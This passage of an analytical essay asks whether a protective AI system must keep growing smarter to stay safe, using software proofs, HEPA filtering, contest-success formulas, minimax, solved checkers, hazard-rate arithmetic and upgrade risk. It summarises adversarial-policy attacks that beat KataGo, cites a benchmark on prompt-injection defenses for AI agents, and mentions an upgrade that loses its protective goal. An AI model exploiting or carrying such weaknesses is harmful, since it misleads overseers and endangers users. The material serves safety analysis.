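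But this evidence comes from models that Mozilla describes as about as good as the best human researchers, and the objection concerns attackers who are far better. New kinds of flaw have also appeared before. A count of flaws made in 2017 would have left out Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in January 2018. It exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. Wrong guesses leave small traces in the timing of later operations, which one program can use to read another's secrets. Processors had worked this way for about two decades, and a program could be vulnerable even if its own code contained no mistake.

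Defenders can remove a whole class of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. Researchers had escaped several times from Firefox's *sandbox*, the closed-off area where it runs each website, by altering basic objects that the rest of the browser relied on. Mozilla froze those objects so that nothing could alter them. This closed the route even though Mozilla did not know which attacks the AI models would later try. According to its records, the models tried it many times and failed. The curl team is similarly replacing direct references to memory, which can outlive what they refer to, with identifiers that the program looks up each time. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented the serious flaw, but that rewriting curl in one would be slow and introduce new problems.

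Layered defenses also help. A flaw in the part of Firefox that displays a page usually gives an attacker control only inside the sandbox, so the attacker needs a second flaw to get out. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of knowing a way through each of two layers, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through both is 1 percent. A new kind of flaw that affected both layers at once would remove that advantage.

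### Proofs and their assumptions

The most thorough way to remove a class of flaw is to prove mathematically that a program has none. Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs separate. They proved that about 8,700 lines of code behave exactly as specified in a precise description of the system. This rules out whole classes of errors, including the kind of memory misuse found in curl. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker, however intelligent, can find an error that the proof excludes.

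The original proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated the code correctly, and that a few hundred lines of low-level code were right. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. But a proof about what a program does doesn't normally cover what an attacker can learn from how long the program takes to run, so a timing attack such as Spectre could work against a system whose code was proved correct.

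A proof can also establish the wrong thing. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network. In 2017, however, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall an old encryption key, which exposed its messages. The proofs were sound but didn't cover when a device should install a key. In the same year, Fonseca and colleagues examined three proved systems for coordinating computers and found 16 bugs. These were in the description of what the system should do, in the tools that checked the proofs, and in the unproved code connecting each system to the outside world, but not in the proved protocols.

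A proof therefore leaves the defender with far fewer openings, mainly the proof's assumptions. More intelligence would help the defender find the doubtful assumptions and write proofs with less work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and at that rate a proof of curl's 176,000 lines would take about 400. An AI that wrote proofs well could greatly reduce this, so more intelligence would still help a lot until most important software has a proof. Once a proof exists, though, the defender can keep its benefit without becoming more capable.

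### Barriers to infection

Some defenses against disease also work without anyone recognizing the attack. A filter stops particles of any origin, so it works without information about a virus's genes. Large particles run into its fibers. Very small ones jitter as air molecules strike them, and so drift into the fibers. Particles in between, at around 0.3 micrometers, are the hardest to catch, but a high-grade HEPA filter still removes at least 99.97 percent of them. Someone designing a virus therefore cannot get it through more easily by making the particles smaller or larger.

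How much this protects people depends on the amount of clean air. Engineers often estimate the risk of catching an airborne disease indoors with the Wells–Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the number of infectious doses each one breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air a visitor breathes per hour, t is the length of the visit in hours, and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Suppose one infectious person breathes out 50 doses an hour, and a visitor who breathes half a cubic meter of air an hour stays for two hours.

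| Clean air per hour | Visitor's risk of infection |
|---|---|
| 100 cubic meters | 39% |
| 1,000 cubic meters | 4.9% |
| 10,000 cubic meters | 0.5% |

By the same equation, if someone designed a pathogen that made people emit ten times as many doses, the room would need ten times as much clean air to keep the risk the same. But defenders can combine barriers. If filters cut the concentration in the room tenfold and a mask removes nine tenths of what remains, the visitor inhales a hundredth of the original dose.

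Germicidal light can disinfect air as well as very heavy ventilation. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a test room and switched on lamps whose light barely penetrates human skin. The number of live bacteria in the air fell by 98 percent, equivalent to replacing the air about 184 times an hour. The light damages molecules that every microbe needs, so it is hard to evade entirely, but some microbes tolerate much more of it than others. Anthrax spores, for instance, are far hardier than most viruses, although anthrax doesn't spread easily between people.

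An attacker could also choose a disease that spreads by touch, food, water or insects. There are only a few such routes, but each needs its own barrier. Air deserves the most attention because airborne diseases can spread quickly among people who only share a room.

An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would normally infect three people, barriers have to prevent more than two thirds of infections. For a disease as contagious as measles, at about 15 people per case, they have to prevent more than 93 percent. Barriers therefore have to cover most of the places where people infect each other. Suppose each case would infect three people, one of them at home, and barriers stop 95 percent of infections everywhere except in homes. Each case then still infects 1.1 people, and the outbreak grows. Perfect barriers in the same places would only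 reduce the number to 1.0. Adding the original barriers to half of all homes would reduce it to about 0.6, and the outbreak would die out.

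## When a rival's progress keeps the contest open

A filter can stop a virus equally well regardless of how intelligent the virus's designer was. In most contests, though, the result depends on the opponent's skill, which may be growing. A protective system that stopped improving could then fall behind even if its own abilities hadn't declined.

### The argument from relative ability

A chess player who gains 100 rating points a year will still fall in the rankings if everyone else gains 200. People who think adversarial tasks never saturate say that protection likewise depends on the defender's ability relative to the attacker's, so a defender who stops improving becomes less secure as attackers improve.

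Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives a formula that makes this exact. It generalizes the simple contest A/(A + D) and comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If D is the defender's strength and A the attacker's, the defender's chance of success is

p = D^m / (D^m + A^m)

The exponent m sets how much a lead is worth. A side that is twice as strong wins 67 percent of the time when m is 1, 80 percent when m is 2, and 89 percent when m is 3. With m = 2, the formula gives these results:

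| Defender's strength | Attacker's strength | Defender's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 20% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% |

If the defender's and attacker's intelligence both grow from 1 to 100, the defender's chance of success stays at 50 percent. It falls to 20 percent if the attacker then doubles while the defender stays at 100. The returns to intelligence don't diminish as long as the rival keeps up, because a 1 percent improvement between equals adds about half a percentage point to the defender's chance whether both sides are at 1 or at 1 million.

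The attacker may also have the last move, and a short lead may be enough to win. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defenses for AI agents that read untrusted text, says defense is hard because "the attacker always moves last" and can adapt to whatever filter the defender has installed. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* answers an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, who took comfort from the lack of any long-run trend in the death rate from war. It argues that many states have destroyed others during a temporary advantage, and that the victims were not helped when defenses later caught up. On this view, a protective system must keep up with its rivals at every moment, not just on average.

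This is a serious argument, but the formula can't prove it. According to *New contest success functions* (2014), the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived the ratio form in 1996 using an assumption called scale invariance, which means that multiplying both sides' strength by the same number leaves their chances unchanged. Anyone who uses the formula to show that equal progress leaves the defender no safer has therefore assumed the conclusion. (In a survey of contest functions, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that economists can derive the ratio form in four different ways. That makes it a sensible default, but none of the derivations is a measurement.)

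Hirshleifer compares it with a formula in which the difference between the two sides matters instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(A − D)))

Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, a defender at 100 facing an attacker at 110 has a 40 percent chance of winning. If both grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 1,100, the chance falls to 2 percent. The ratio formula with m = 2 gives 45 percent in both cases. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Both formulas use resources such as troops as inputs, so applying either to intelligence is a further guess.

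In both formulas, an attacker who grows strong enough will almost always beat a defender who stays the same. Software with a finite number of flaws is an exception, since an attacker can't find an eleventh flaw in a program that has ten. Games with fixed rules provide more exceptions, some of them proven.

### A guarantee against any opponent

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*. It covers games in which two players each have a finite number of strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*. Players may also choose at random between strategies, with whatever probabilities they like. Let M(i, j) be the defender's result when the defender uses strategy i and the attacker uses strategy j, and let x and y be the probabilities with which they choose. Then

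max over x of min over y of Σ x(i) M(i, j) y(j) = min over y of max over x of Σ x(i) M(i, j) y(j) = v

The left side is the best average result the defender can guarantee, even if the attacker knows the probabilities x. The middle is the lowest average result the attacker can hold the defender to, even if the defender knows y. The theorem is that these are equal, and the number they share, v, is called the *value* of the game. A defender who uses the right probabilities will average at least v against any opponent, however clever, but no defender can average more than v against an opponent who also plays perfectly.

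Suppose a defender has two patrols to guard ten equally valuable targets. An attacker strikes one target without knowing where the patrols are, and the attack fails if a patrol is there. If the defender picks two targets to guard at random each day, each attack has a 20 percent chance of failing, whichever target the attacker chooses.

With two patrols and ten targets, no plan can guarantee stopping more than 20 percent of attacks. The targets' probabilities of being patrolled add up to two, so at least one target is patrolled no more than 20 percent of the time, and an attacker who works out the plan will strike there. An attacker who can't work it out can choose a target at random, and the patrols will stop 20 percent of attacks. A defender can already reach that limit by choosing two targets at random, and a superintelligence with the same two patrols could do no better against a sensible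 attacker. A third patrol would raise the figure to 30 percent.

Reasoning helps more when the targets differ, but only up to a point. Suppose one of the ten is a hospital, and losing it would do three units of damage, while losing any other target would do one. If the defender still guards all ten equally, the attacker will choose the hospital and do 2.4 units of damage on average. The best plan guards the hospital five days in seven and each other target one day in seven, which cuts the average damage to 6/7 of a unit wherever the attacker strikes. The defender can find this plan with a short calculation and prevent almost two thirds of the damage, but can't reduce it further by reasoning more.

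More intelligence can still help against a careless opponent. A defender who notices that the attacker always strikes on the same street can put a patrol there and stop every attack. But moving the patrol means giving up the safe plan, and the attacker may be using the pattern as a trap.

The theorem guarantees that a best strategy exists but doesn't make it easy to find, and the value may be as poor as 20 percent. Some games with infinitely many strategies have no value at all. The guarantee applies to a real defense only if the players are playing the game that the defender analyzed.

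### Checkers and chess

Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, lost a match for the human world championship in 1992, took the title in 1994, and by 1996 was much stronger than any person. But its makers didn't know whether a still better player could beat it. Dozens of computers worked on the problem almost continuously from 1989, and *Checkers is solved* (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

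A program that follows this proof can't lose to any opponent, even one a million times as intelligent. It can permanently stop improving without falling behind, which the ratio formula rules out.

Nobody has solved chess, but many experts think that it too is a draw with perfect play. In correspondence chess, players may use computers freely and think about a move for days. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 120 games in one world championship produced only one decisive result, leaving aside a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. In the current final, 54 percent of the games had finished by August 2026, all as draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

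We can also check how much a lead is worth. *Time odds matches* reports games in which the chess program Stockfish 14 played itself with unequal thinking time:

| Seconds per side | Score of the side with more time | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 4 | 55.1% | 83.4% |
| 4 against 8 | 52.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 against 16 | 53.4% | 89.2% |

These scores count a draw as half a win. The ratio formula with m = 2 would give a side with twice the strength a score of 80 percent, and m would have to be between about 0.1 and 0.3 to match these scores. Doubling a program's thinking time doesn't double its strength, which could explain some of the difference. The draws are harder to explain, because the formula gives the same result for a given ratio at every level, while here the weaker side becomes harder to beat as both sides think longer.

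A draw is a success for a defender who only needs to avoid losing. In the last row, the side with half as much time lost only about 9 percent of the games.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

Go also has fixed rules and a finite board, so a perfect player could guarantee the game's value. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it was not close to that guarantee. They trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

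Yet the opponent was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by drawing it into blunders that a person would not make. KataGo lost despite being far ahead of its attacker in general ability. This counts against the argument from relative ability, because no single measure of strength can rank three players who beat one another in a circle.

Wang and colleagues use *exploitability* to mean how much a perfectly chosen opponent gains beyond the value of the game. A defender who guards the same two targets every day is highly exploitable, because an attacker who knows this will never meet a patrol. A player who follows the checkers proof has an exploitability of zero. KataGo's results against people had hidden how exploitable it was, because ordinary opponents almost never found its weak spots.

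KataGo's developers repaired the program by having it practice positions like those in the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker trained against the new version, it won 92 percent of its games.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of attack and repair. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, which had trained against it, won 90 percent of the time using about a quarter as much computation. A program with a different kind of neural network was also vulnerable, losing 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

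The repairs did make attacks require more resources, and searching further ahead also helped the defender. When the program that had been through nine rounds of repairs searched much further ahead, the last attacker's win rate dropped from 90 to 42 percent. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent of its games when the defender searched a little but only 4 percent when it searched eight times as much.

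Repairing a known weakness also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained on enough attacks might become fully secure, but nine rounds are too few to tell whether new attacks would run out after many more. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on one idea, which people can easily learn to defend against. A defender that understood the idea, instead of memorizing examples, might have blocked all those variations at once. KataGo lacked this kind of intelligence, and a protective system might gain a lot from it.

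The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an AI system for correcting errors in quantum computers. Further training cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96 percent. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which became the main route of attack.

In both Go studies, attackers could practice against an unchanging copy of the defender as often as they liked. Enemies who got a copy of a protective system that had stopped upgrading could do the same. Keeping the system secret or letting it learn from each new attack would help. Tseng and colleagues propose defenses that change while the attacker is still searching for a weakness. A system could do this without becoming more intelligent in general, although even small changes would need checking.

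### How a closed contest reopens

The patrols' 20 percent figure depends on having ten targets, two patrols and an attacker who can't see the patrols. If attackers find ten more targets, the figure falls to 10 percent. If the defender doesn't know about the new targets, attacks on them will always succeed.

Deception works differently. Suppose informants begin to report where the next attack will come, and the defender sends the patrols there. Attackers who learn of this can plant a false report and strike somewhere else. The defender could go back to ignoring all reports and stopping 20 percent of attacks, so lies alone can't push a careful defender below that level. But to do better, the defender has to tell true reports from false ones, and more intelligence might keep helping with this new contest for a long time.

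Attackers may also change what the defender can do, for example by blocking the road a patrol uses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on AI programs that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. An adversary removed some of their moves during play. In the smaller of two versions of poker, with 50 possible states, choosing carefully which moves to remove gave the adversary 2.2 times the advantage of removing them at random. In the larger version, with 5,531 states, it gave 4.8 times the advantage. Training the programs for longer didn't let them recover, because their skill was in the original game and removing moves had changed it.

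Computer chess organizers keep their contests open by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid draws, as The Spectator explains. In the top computer championship, 81 of the 100 games were draws in the final that ended in October 2019, but only 36 were in the 2026 final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Because organizers choose the starting positions, this drop may not mean that stronger programs draw less often. *ICCF tries to value draws* (Kaan and Williamson, 2025) discusses a correspondence tournament that has also begun using such positions.

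However, a contest reopened by a change in the game may start to close again. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), the program AlphaZero learned nine variants of chess from scratch and played itself. In "torpedo" chess, where a pawn may advance two squares at any time, White scored 56.8 percent with one second per move and 54.0 percent with a minute per move. In ordinary chess, White's score fell from 51.8 to 50.8 percent. In every variant, the share of draws rose with thinking time. Attackers who want a contest to stay open therefore need to keep changing the game.

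When AI models learn by playing themselves at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, they soon draw every time and have nothing more to learn. In *GameSmith* (2026), training on hundreds of newly generated games kept the share of draws between 3 and 15 percent. The designers had screened out games that rarely produced a winner, so this isn't evidence that new games usually produce one. It does show that a large supply of games can keep a contest open, even though models might eventually draw every time at each game.

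W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems, described what a growing set of attacks demands of a defender. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he called it the *law of requisite variety*. If each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If a defender has four responses to 12 kinds of attack, there will be at least three different outcomes, so it can't always get the one it wants. It would need 12 responses to do that. A more intelligent system can choose better among its responses, but it can't reduce the number of outcomes below three without adding more responses.

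The law applies well to vaccines, since a new virus often needs a new vaccine. It doesn't apply to air filters, because its condition fails when a single filter gives the same safe outcome for many different viruses. A growing set of attacks therefore doesn't always require a growing set of defenses. The strongest defenses in *AutoDojo* followed this principle by limiting which sources could influence an AI agent's actions, rather than trying to recognize every malicious text.

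### Arms races in nature

In biology, the Red Queen's hypothesis describes contests in which both sides improve and neither gets ahead. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) after finding that, within many groups of organisms, a species' chance of going extinct didn't seem to fall the longer it had existed. He suggested that each species keeps adapting, but its rivals, predators and parasites adapt too. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

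The comparison suits germs that evolve around a vaccine and criminals who copy whatever has worked for others, but it is weaker elsewhere. Later biologists have disputed how constant extinction rates are, and changes in climate can also keep them from falling. Defenders can also plan ahead, which evolution can't, by proving a program correct or installing filters before anyone has designed a virus. Arms races in nature also sometimes stop. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared poisonous newts with the snakes that eat them. In about a third of the places they studied, the snakes had won, at least for the time being, because they could tolerate far more poison than the local newts carried.

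*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) explains why one side may pull ahead. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Slow rabbits therefore leave fewer descendants, but a fox can fail often and still have cubs, so natural selection favors speed more strongly in rabbits than in foxes.

Hirshleifer's model gives a similar result when each side chooses how much to invest. Suppose the defender values success at 400 and the attacker at 100. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the defender invests about 66 and the attacker invests nothing, so the defender has a 93 percent chance of success. In the ratio form with m = 1, the defender invests 64 and the attacker 16, which gives the defender an 80 percent chance. Humanity has more to lose from a catastrophe than almost any attacker has to gain, so it could afford to spend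 far more on staying ahead.

But even a 93 percent chance is far too low if one failure would be a catastrophe, and a fanatic may value success above life. People also underinvest in protection when each hopes that others will pay for it. Dawkins and Krebs point out that a rare enemy has an advantage too. Few of its victims' ancestors ever met one, so there has been little selection for a defense, while the enemy depends on beating its victims every time. Similarly, planned pandemics are so rare that most hospitals and governments have never had to adapt to one.

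### Whether the set of attacks stops growing

If the set of possible attacks is fixed, a defender can eventually counter all of them and stop improving, whatever its rivals become. If the set can grow, the pace of growth matters. Suppose attackers discover ten new kinds of attack in the first decade, and compare three ways the pace might change:

| New kinds of attack per decade | In the tenth decade | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years |
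|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 10, 10, 10, 10... | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Slowing gradually: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5... | 1 | 29 | 52 |
| Halving: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25... | 0.02 | 20 | 20 |

In the bottom row, a defender who can counter about 20 kinds of attack needs no further improvement. In the middle row, new kinds of attack never stop appearing, but after the first century one appears only about once every 40 years, so people might be able to handle each with a carefully checked upgrade. Only in the top row does the system have to keep improving at the same pace.

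Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The laws of physics don't change, so there may be only so many fundamentally different ways to do harm, and a mature technology should hold fewer surprises than a new one. Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find supports this, because it applies to attackers too. But history doesn't yet show a slowdown. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that wars killing more than one in a thousand of the world's people were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. A commenter replies that the reason may be that wars now involve more of the planet at once, not that weapons have become more destructive.

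The table is also based on research continuing at a steady pace. Advanced AI could do decades of research in a few years, so the same 20 kinds of attack might arrive almost together. A defender would then need to be most capable during that surge, even if hardly any new attacks came later. Unless people had first capped its rivals' ability to find new attacks, a protective system that stopped upgrading before the surge could be overwhelmed by attacks it would have had time to counter if they had arrived more slowly.

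## Why small remaining risks can keep more ability valuable

When a single failure would be a catastrophe, improving a protective system that already stops nearly every attack can still greatly raise the chance of survival. A system that stops 99 percent of attacks has only a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row. Cutting its failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 90 percent, and cutting it to 0.01 percent raises it to 99 percent.

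If each of N independent attacks succeeds with a small probability f, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

Further improvement stops mattering only when the expected number of failures, fN, is far below one, where f is the chance of failure per attack and N is the number of attacks. A defense that stops 99.9 percent of attacks has a 99 percent chance of stopping all of ten attacks, but almost no chance of stopping all of ten thousand.

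### Hazard rates

Nobody knows how many attacks will happen in a century, so it is easier to work with the *hazard rate* r, the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If r is constant, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−rT) and the expected survival time is 1/r. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the expected survival time is 1,000 years, but the chance of catastrophe in the first century is still about 10 percent.

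Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same formula to AI agents doing long tasks. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of a certain length can finish tasks about a seventieth as long with 99 percent reliability. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the length by ten. By the same arithmetic, people facing a hazard of 0.1 percent a year have a 99 percent chance of surviving for ten years, but a 99.9 percent chance of surviving for only one.

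Cutting the annual hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 percent adds 9,000 years to expected survival, and the next tenfold cut adds 90,000. On this measure, each tenfold cut brings a larger gain than the one before.

### Risks that intelligence cannot remove

Some of the hazard may be beyond the reach of any reasoner. If this floor is 0.01 percent a year, expected survival can't exceed 10,000 years:

| Removable hazard per year | Expected survival with the floor | Expected survival without it |
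|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 909 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 5,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.001% | 9,091 years | 100,000 years |
| 0.0001% | 9,901 years | 1,000,000 years |
| None | 10,000 years | No limit |

The first two tenfold cuts each add about 4,100 years, and the third adds only 810. More ability therefore remains valuable until the removable hazard is well below the floor. For someone who cares only about the next century, the gains shrink sooner. The first cut raises the chance of surviving 100 years from 90 to 98 percent, but the second raises it only to 98.9 percent.

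Natural risks are probably too small to account for the table's floor of 0.01 percent a year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes of human extinction have a combined hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is less than 1/87 of that floor. A floor that high would have to come mostly from people and their machines. Attackers might work where the system has no sensors, or use missiles with decoys that no sensor can tell from warheads. A government might start a nuclear war that the system has no authority to stop.

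Most of these floors could change. With the removable hazard at 0.001 percent, even a perfect reasoner could raise expected survival only from 9,091 to 10,000 years. If people instead halved the floor, perhaps by allowing more sensors or dismantling some missiles, it would rise to about 16,700 years.

Reducing one risk is also worth less when the other risks are higher. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) considers a $250 billion program that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. On one estimate of that risk, the program costs $18 to $50 per year of human life saved if the total risk of extinction is 1 percent per century. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk is 20 percent per century, because something else will probably kill the people the program saves or prevent their descendants from being born.

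### Failures with a common cause

These figures all assume that failures are independent, but a single weakness can cause many of them. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of having a blind spot that makes it lose to 10 percent of attacks, and otherwise it stops them all. Its average failure rate is 1 percent, but its chance of surviving 100 attacks is 90 percent, compared with 37 percent if failures were independent.

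Ordinary improvement does little for such a system. Halving its failure rate in the bad case, from 10 to 5 percent, would leave the overall chance of survival at about 90 percent, because at least one of the 100 attacks would still almost certainly succeed in that case. Halving the chance of having the blind spot would raise the overall chance of survival to 95 percent.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* considers a forecaster who puts the chance of nuclear war at 5 percent a year. If that rate were known and fixed, the chance of a century without nuclear war would be 0.6 percent. But a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should lower the estimate after each peaceful year, which raises the chance to 17 percent. With more realistic inputs, the same adjustment lowers the chance of a nuclear war within a century from 76 to 57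 percent. Treating an uncertain rate as known therefore exaggerates both the long-run danger and the benefit of an upgrade.

Backups are less useful, however, when the same cause can disable more than one of them. Two independent layers of defense that each fail 1 percent of the time give a 99 percent chance of surviving 100 attacks. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables both, the chance drops to 90 percent. Two copies of the same AI model would probably share many weaknesses, and making both more intelligent would help only if it removed the shared ones.

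One failure can also lead to the next, as when language models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were no less prone to this, but that models trained to reason at length before answering were largely free of it.

### How the value of safety depends on later risk

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a simple model of what preventing one is worth. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r, this time per century, that humanity dies out. The expected value of the future is then

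V = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 percent, and 999 centuries' worth if r is 0.1 percent.

*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, uses this model to value an action that cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f. The action raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus V for the future, a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but it also reduces the expected value of the future being saved. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent.

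A protective system would be meant to lower the risk for as long as it runs. If it cuts the risk by f in every century, the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

A 10 percent cut is then worth just over half a century if r is 20 percent, but 111 centuries if r is 0.1 percent. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower risk across such distant centuries. A protective system might be an exception, but only if it kept its abilities and goals for all that time.

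Safety now is most valuable if risk is high today and will soon fall, a situation many writers call a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Thorstad finds little evidence that risk will fall this way.

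Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why wealth could reduce risk without a more intelligent protective system, provided that governments make roughly sensible choices. Richer people lose less by giving up some consumption, and have more to lose if they die. In the model, new technology raises both the hazard and the consumption people could have, and they can give up some of that consumption to lower the hazard. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology times the square of the share of possible consumption that people keep. If technology quadruples and people who had kept all of it now keep half, the hazard is unchanged, but they consume twice as much as before. If they keep 40 percent, the hazard falls by more than a third and they still consume 60 percent more than before.

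Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that humanity can hope to survive indefinitely only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number. A hazard that never falls, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord gives an example of a hazard that falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent this century and falls by a tenth each century, the risks add up to only 10 percent, so humanity has about a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk were instead 1 percent this century, 1/2 percent the next, then 1/3 percent, 1/4 percent and so on, the total would grow without limit, and catastrophe would be certain even though each century was safer than the last.

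Requiring safety to last forever may be too strict. *What is existential security* points out that if the universe can support life for only another trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to a total risk of about 1 percent.

These results count against the idea that stopping progress is safe. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. But their argument is about technology as a whole. A protective system could stop upgrading itself while people kept building better vaccines and telescopes, and the hazard could keep falling.

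### When an upgrade is worth its risk

Suppose an upgrade has a probability u of causing a catastrophe at once, for instance because the new system no longer has the goal of protecting people. If it succeeds, the yearly hazard falls from r to r′. The chance of surviving T years is e^(−rT) without the upgrade and (1 − u)e^(−r′T) with it, so upgrading improves the chance only if

(r − r′)T > −ln(1 − u)

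With u at 2 percent, the right-hand side is 0.0202. If each upgrade halves the hazard, the time it takes to pay for itself doubles with each one:

| Hazard before | Hazard after | Years until the upgrade pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 40 |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 81 |
| 0.025% | 0.0125% | 162 |

The tenth halving of the hazard would take about 20,700 years to prevent as much risk as the upgrade adds, and ten such upgrades would together carry an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster. Accepting the first two upgrades and refusing the third gives people the best chance of surviving the next century. People who expect the hazard to vanish within 30 years anyway would do better to refuse even the first, because it could then reduce their risk by at most 1.5 percentage points, less than the risk it adds.

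The answer changes if the goal is to maximize humanity's expected years of survival. Expected survival is 1/r without the upgrade and (1 − u)/r′ with it, so the upgrade is worthwhile whenever u is less than 1 − r′/r. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this rule to whether to launch superintelligence at all, and compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, mostly because it would end aging, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

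By the same rule, an upgrade that halved the hazard would be worth a 49 percent chance of immediate catastrophe. I think most people would reasonably refuse that gamble. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, nearly everyone alive would die of something else before a catastrophe came, so the upgrade would risk their lives mostly to benefit people in later centuries. Bostrom's patients, by contrast, stand to gain the extra years themselves.

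With a floor on the hazard, upgrades eventually stop being worth their risk, even for someone who counts all future years equally. Suppose the floor is 0.01 percent, the removable hazard starts at 0.1 percent, and each upgrade halves the removable part at a 2 percent risk. The first eight upgrades raise expected survival, but the ninth lowers it because so little removable hazard remains that halving it would cut the total hazard by less than 2 percent.

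### What waiting adds

People can also postpone an upgrade while they make it safer. Each year of delay adds r − r′ of risk, which is 0.05 percentage points for the first upgrade in the table. If more testing cuts the upgrade's 2 percent risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 0.2 points, four times what the delay adds. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 14 years, by which time the upgrade's risk is below 0.5 percent. But if the hazard were 1 percent a year, each year of delay would add 0.5 points, more than the testing removes, and it would be better to upgrade at once.

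Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favor acting early. In the same example, if the upgrade's risk halved every month, people would need to wait only about eight months. If it fell by a hundredth of its value each year, they would gain 0.02 points and lose 0.05 for each year they waited, so they should upgrade immediately or not at all. The longest waits are warranted when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If rivals' progress is raising the hazard, each year of delay also does more harm than the last.

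### Why nobody can yet fill in the numbers

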